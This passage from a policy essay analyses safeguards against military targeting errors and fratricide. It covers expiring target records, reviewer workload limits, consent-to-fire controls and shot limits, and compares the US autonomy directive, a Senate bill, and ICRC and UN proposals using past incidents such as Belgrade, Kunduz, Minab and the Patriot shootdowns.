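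The date should be that of the last observation showing that a building still had its military function. An image showing only that the building was still standing would not count. At Minab, analysts reportedly looked at the building several times and kept the old label, so a time limit that restarted at every review would have allowed the strike.

The right lifetime for a record depends on how quickly places change. If 1 percent of the buildings in a database change use each year, about 1 percent of year-old records are wrong, and nearly 10 percent of ten-year-old ones. Offices and warehouses probably change use more often than airfields, so their records need shorter lifetimes.

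How much the checks delay strikes depends mostly on when staff begin them. If 300 of 1,000 targets have expired and each takes half an hour to check, the 150 hours of work would take ten analysts on eight-hour shifts a little under two days. A command that starts on the first morning of the war has to hold back those 300 targets until they are checked, but starting a week earlier avoids the delay. Commanders would no doubt want a way to override the block, and the override would work better if a named officer had to sign for each target rather than for the whole list.

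No-strike entries need the opposite default and should stay in force until someone has evidence that the place has closed. If the expiry rule applied to them, a hospital would lose its protection when nobody had reviewed its entry for five years.

An expiry date would have done nothing in Belgrade, where the coordinate in the folder was new and wrong from the start.

### Independent sources and automated cross-checks

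A second source would have helped in Belgrade if it had located the procurement office without using the same maps and street numbers. A foreign phone book may protect against common-cause error better than another classified database.

After the second shootdown, an Air Force controller had to approve each Patriot shot. This independent check drew on information from outside the battery, which might have saved both aircraft, but the delay exposed troops on the ground to missiles. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held that authority in 2017. Independent checks carry much less risk when the target is a building, because a day's delay seldom lets the target escape. Sometimes no second source exists, and a commander then has to decide whether the target is worth attacking based on a single source.

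Software can make some of these comparisons automatically. In Kunduz, it could have searched for protected places near the coordinates that the gunship crew sent to Bagram and found the hospital in the minute before the crew fired. For old records like Minab's, it could compare the label with recent satellite images, other intelligence tools and public maps. Palantir added similar functions to Maven after the Minab strike, but nobody has published how many errors they find.

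The main drawback of checking target records against public maps is the time analysts spend on false alarms. If software compared 10,000 records and wrongly flagged 2 percent, analysts would have to review 200 false alerts. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 67 hours, which is manageable in peacetime but probably not on the eve of a war. A command could run the comparison every month and hold back only the targets with unresolved discrepancies.

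### Limits on targets per reviewer

A daily limit on how many targets one person may approve would have affected the officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. With a limit of 20 targets in an eight-hour shift, an officer would have 24 minutes for each target.

At the Iran campaign's steady rate of 300 to 500 targets a day, a command would need 15 to 25 reviewers for this, and about 50 on the first day. Three separate reviews of each target would triple these numbers, which would still be a small staff for a campaign of that size. In a sudden war, though, a command may not have enough trained reviewers available and would have to hold back targets until it found more.

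No published experiment has tested such a limit on real targeting staff. It would do little if the instructions stayed the same, because a reviewer whose only task is to confirm that the target is a man learns nothing more in 24 minutes than in 20 seconds. The limit works only with a list of what the reviewer has to check, such as whether the phone still belongs to the same person.

### Controls on the decision to fire

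Separate commands for readying and firing, such as the explicit-consent control the Army later adopted, would probably have prevented the launch on 2 April 2003, if Hawley is right that the tactical director only meant to prepare. A separate firing command adds a few seconds to each engagement. Against a salvo of 20 missiles, five seconds for each would add up to 100 seconds, longer than some of the missiles would take to arrive, so a crew would need a way to consent to engaging a whole group at once.

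Requiring explicit consent to fire would not have protected the Tornado if the Patriot crew deliberately chose to fire. CSET states that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Accounts differ on which mode the systems were in, but if CSET is right, a consent requirement can prevent accidental launches and still do little to stop a crew from choosing to fire at a misidentified target.

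Displays that show which sensors have failed address a different problem, the one on the Gettysburg, where the crew treated missing IFF replies as informative when the equipment was broken. The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which CSET also discusses, suggests how such a display can fail. Inconsistent speed readings shut off the autopilot, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. The cockpit systems issued so many alerts that the pilots did not recognise the stall, even though one of them was a stall warning.

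A display for an air-defence crew would be better if it showed what a fault means for the decision to fire, rather than a list of fault codes. A line beside the track could read "no IFF reply: receiver not working". The faults on the Gettysburg came and went for weeks, so this line would have appeared often and some sailors would have stopped noticing it. A crew that disregards missing replies also loses one way to recognise a real missile, and holding fire on every unidentified track could lead to the loss of a carrier with thousands of people aboard. The ship could instead ask an aircraft or another vessel to identify the track, if one is close enough and has working equipment.

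### Limits on area, time and shots

These limits are most useful against class errors, because they restrict the attacks a faulty rule can cause even when nobody knows the rule is faulty. In Kuwait in 2003, planners could have barred automatic or self-defence shots along the published approach to Ali Al Salem air base. The Tornado would then have been safe even with a failed transponder and the wrong label. The Defense Science Board's safe corridors for returning aircraft apply the same idea. But a real anti-radiation missile could come down the same corridor, so the limit suits places where friendly flights are common and such enemy missiles are rare.

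A time limit forces someone to make the decision again. The Gettysburg crew assumed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If that assumption had expired after ten minutes, an officer would have had to check with the carrier again.

A limit on the number of shots cannot protect the first victim, but a required check after one launch might have spared the second F/A-18 crew their narrow escape. If press reports are right that a single Kuwaiti pilot shot down all three F-15Es in 2026, a similar check could have saved two of those aircraft. But a battery that stopped after each shot would soon be destroyed in a heavy missile attack. Designers could instead require permission to continue firing after a set number of shots, and commanders could raise that number when they expect a salvo.

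Nobody has tested these limits in an experiment, so the evidence for them comes from calculation and from estimates of how they would have changed past accidents. Unlike training and warnings, they work even when the crew is tired or mistaken. But they depend on whoever sets them, and a planner who doesn't know where the friendly flights are will draw the corridor in the wrong place.

### Aborting an attack after launch

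Operators have a poor record of aborting mistaken engagements. Patriot operators could have aborted both missions in 2003 but did not, and nobody on the Gettysburg appears to have called off its second missile. In each case, the crew would have had to discover its mistake within seconds of making it.

Slower weapons leave more time to catch a targeting error after launch. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so it takes more than an hour to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away, and newer versions can receive instructions in flight. That hour helps only if someone keeps checking the target. At Minab, the people watching the missile had no reason to abort because they had the same record as the people who had launched it. Staff could use the flight time to compare the target with recent images one last time, although by then everyone involved has a strong reason to expect the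 target to be right.

Aborting also has drawbacks. If a weapon turns away when it loses contact, an enemy can easily defeat it by jamming, as with Ukraine's drones. A missile that turns away also has to come down somewhere, and it could cause harm there.

### The American directive and its revision

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012, and the 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). According to Lawfare, the directive only determines when a more autonomous system needs an extra review by senior officials before development, although many people believe that it bans some kinds of weapon.

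The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A system must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Its displays must give trained operators clear feedback about its status. These requirements match the limits and sensor displays described above. The directive sets no limit on the age of a target record and no minimum number of independent sources for it.

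The directive's definitions also leave most of the accidents outside the extra review. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human input, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or groups of targets "that have been selected by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The Belgrade bombs and the Minab missile flew to points that people had chosen, so the extra review would not apply to weapons like them. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, which covers most uses of Aegis and Patriot. It mainly covers how a weapon behaves after activation, but many specification errors enter earlier.

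Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive defines an "appropriate level" of judgment or names who decides. It also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall" with "will", a weaker word in law, though a Pentagon official attributed the change to house style. Allied wording is no more precise. The Cove compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An engineer or officer could not tell from any of these phrases whether 20 seconds per target is enough.

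On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In a letter published by his office, Senator Gallego asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. In July, with the update still pending, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

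CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This would close a gap, since a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones can do more damage than any one of them. But the proposed definition covers only systems that select and engage "without further intervention by a human operator". It would exclude Maven and Lavender because people approve the targets these systems propose, however quickly they do so.

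Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version mostly leaves these matters to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

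The records and the repository could be the most useful part of the bill. With a repository, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have learned about the false tracks in Jordan. But it would help only if crews and developers read it, and units might report fewer near misses if they expected punishment.

### The Red Cross and United Nations proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed stricter limits in 2021. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it recommends limiting the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation, and allow its use only where there are no civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise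 the weapon and switch it off in time.

Restricting a machine to targets that are "military by nature" is sensible because it avoids the question of function that makes buildings so difficult. The restriction offers less protection against fratricide, because friendly aircraft such as the Tornado and the F/A-18s are also military by nature.

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft text adopts much of the ICRC's approach to regulation, including limits on target types, duration, area and scale. In September 2025, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The group's mandate required it to report to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026 but left open whether the result would be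 a treaty.

| Text | Types of target | Area, time and scale | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No general limit | Within the time and area the commander intended | Pentagon policy, with a revision ordered in June 2026 |
| Senate committee's bill | No general limit | Operators must be able to intervene | None unless Congress passes it |
| ICRC position (2021) | No people; mainly objects military by nature | Limits on all three | None |
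| UN draft text | Limits, which states would set | Limits on all three | None without an agreement |

The UN group decides by consensus, so one state can block a binding text. Even a treaty adopted in November would not bind any state until enough states had ratified it. The proposals also cover only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so adopting all of them would not have changed the rules for the Minab strike.

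### Requiring a person to approve every attack

Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. They draw the figure partly from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People given less than about three seconds could form almost no understanding of a situation, and their understanding improved with more time, up to about seven seconds.

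Drivers can see the road and the other cars, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol, so the same five seconds may help less in a control van. The proposal also exempts time-critical defensive systems and lets commanders waive the rule if they notify Congress. It would therefore not have applied to the Patriot and Aegis accidents, and the Tornado's crew seems to have had about a minute anyway. The rule makes more sense for weapons such as self-guiding drones, which might otherwise attack a series of objects before anyone had looked at one.

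Even if people often approve wrong targets, supporters of human approval can cite Scharre's point that an operator may still prevent a second mistake. That benefit disappears when the radio link fails or nobody learns what the first attack hit.

### Relying on design and testing

Hawley supports human control but doubts that requiring it achieves much. For roughly 20 years American air defences had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users thought they had met the requirement if there was "a warm body" at the console. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts similarly argue, in a 2021 study cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that decades of automated air defence have made human control "meaning-less" in practice.

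If approval is often nominal, it makes sense to put more effort into finding faults before a weapon reaches the field. Americans for Responsible Innovation also supports this, and proposes that suppliers provide a standard document covering each AI system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon can buy it.

But testing, like approval, can be a formality if nobody acts on the results. Patriot's developers did not fully correct misclassifications they knew about. Army testers also tended to treat the soldiers' performance as secondary, so they mostly measured the hardware and software. By contrast, poor test results and controllers' reluctance stopped an automated air traffic control system in the 1990s, after the US government had spent more than $3.5 billion on it.

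The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for showing that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testing could still catch the kind of broad criteria that led to the Tornado shootdown, if testers flew friendly aircraft past a battery along real approach routes. Testing the missile could not have found the wrong label at Minab, because the label was in a database.

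### Using automation to catch human mistakes

Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, starts from the errors people make without autonomous weapons. He studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the American military and found that forces often harmed civilians because they had mistaken them for fighters. He argues that human control extends across the whole targeting process, not just the final approval. In his view, software could make that process safer by warning of a protected site near the aim point, civilians entering the area, or signs that a crew is targeting the wrong object.

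The attacks on the Kunduz hospital and Flight 655 support his view, because fairly simple software might have exposed both mistakes. There is much less evidence that such tools reduce harm in actual wars. Airwars found no sign that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, and Maven reportedly failed to flag the bad intelligence about Minab.

The effect of a software error depends on what the software is allowed to do. If it can only pause an attack, its mistakes cause delays and missed targets, but if it can also propose targets, it can add wrong ones to the list. When one program does both using the same database, its warnings are likely to miss the errors that led it to propose a wrong target.

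People may also check less carefully when a machine is checking too. Suppose reviewers miss 10 percent of wrong targets on their own, and a program whose mistakes are independent of theirs catches half of all wrong targets. Adding the program would reduce the combined miss rate to 5 percent if the reviewers stayed as careful as before. If they relaxed and missed 20 percent, the combined rate would be 10 percent again.

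A command could test for this by planting known errors in practice target lists, as Skitka did in her simulated cockpit. It would need to count the errors caught by the software, by staff and by neither, and repeat the exercise after staff had used the software for several months.
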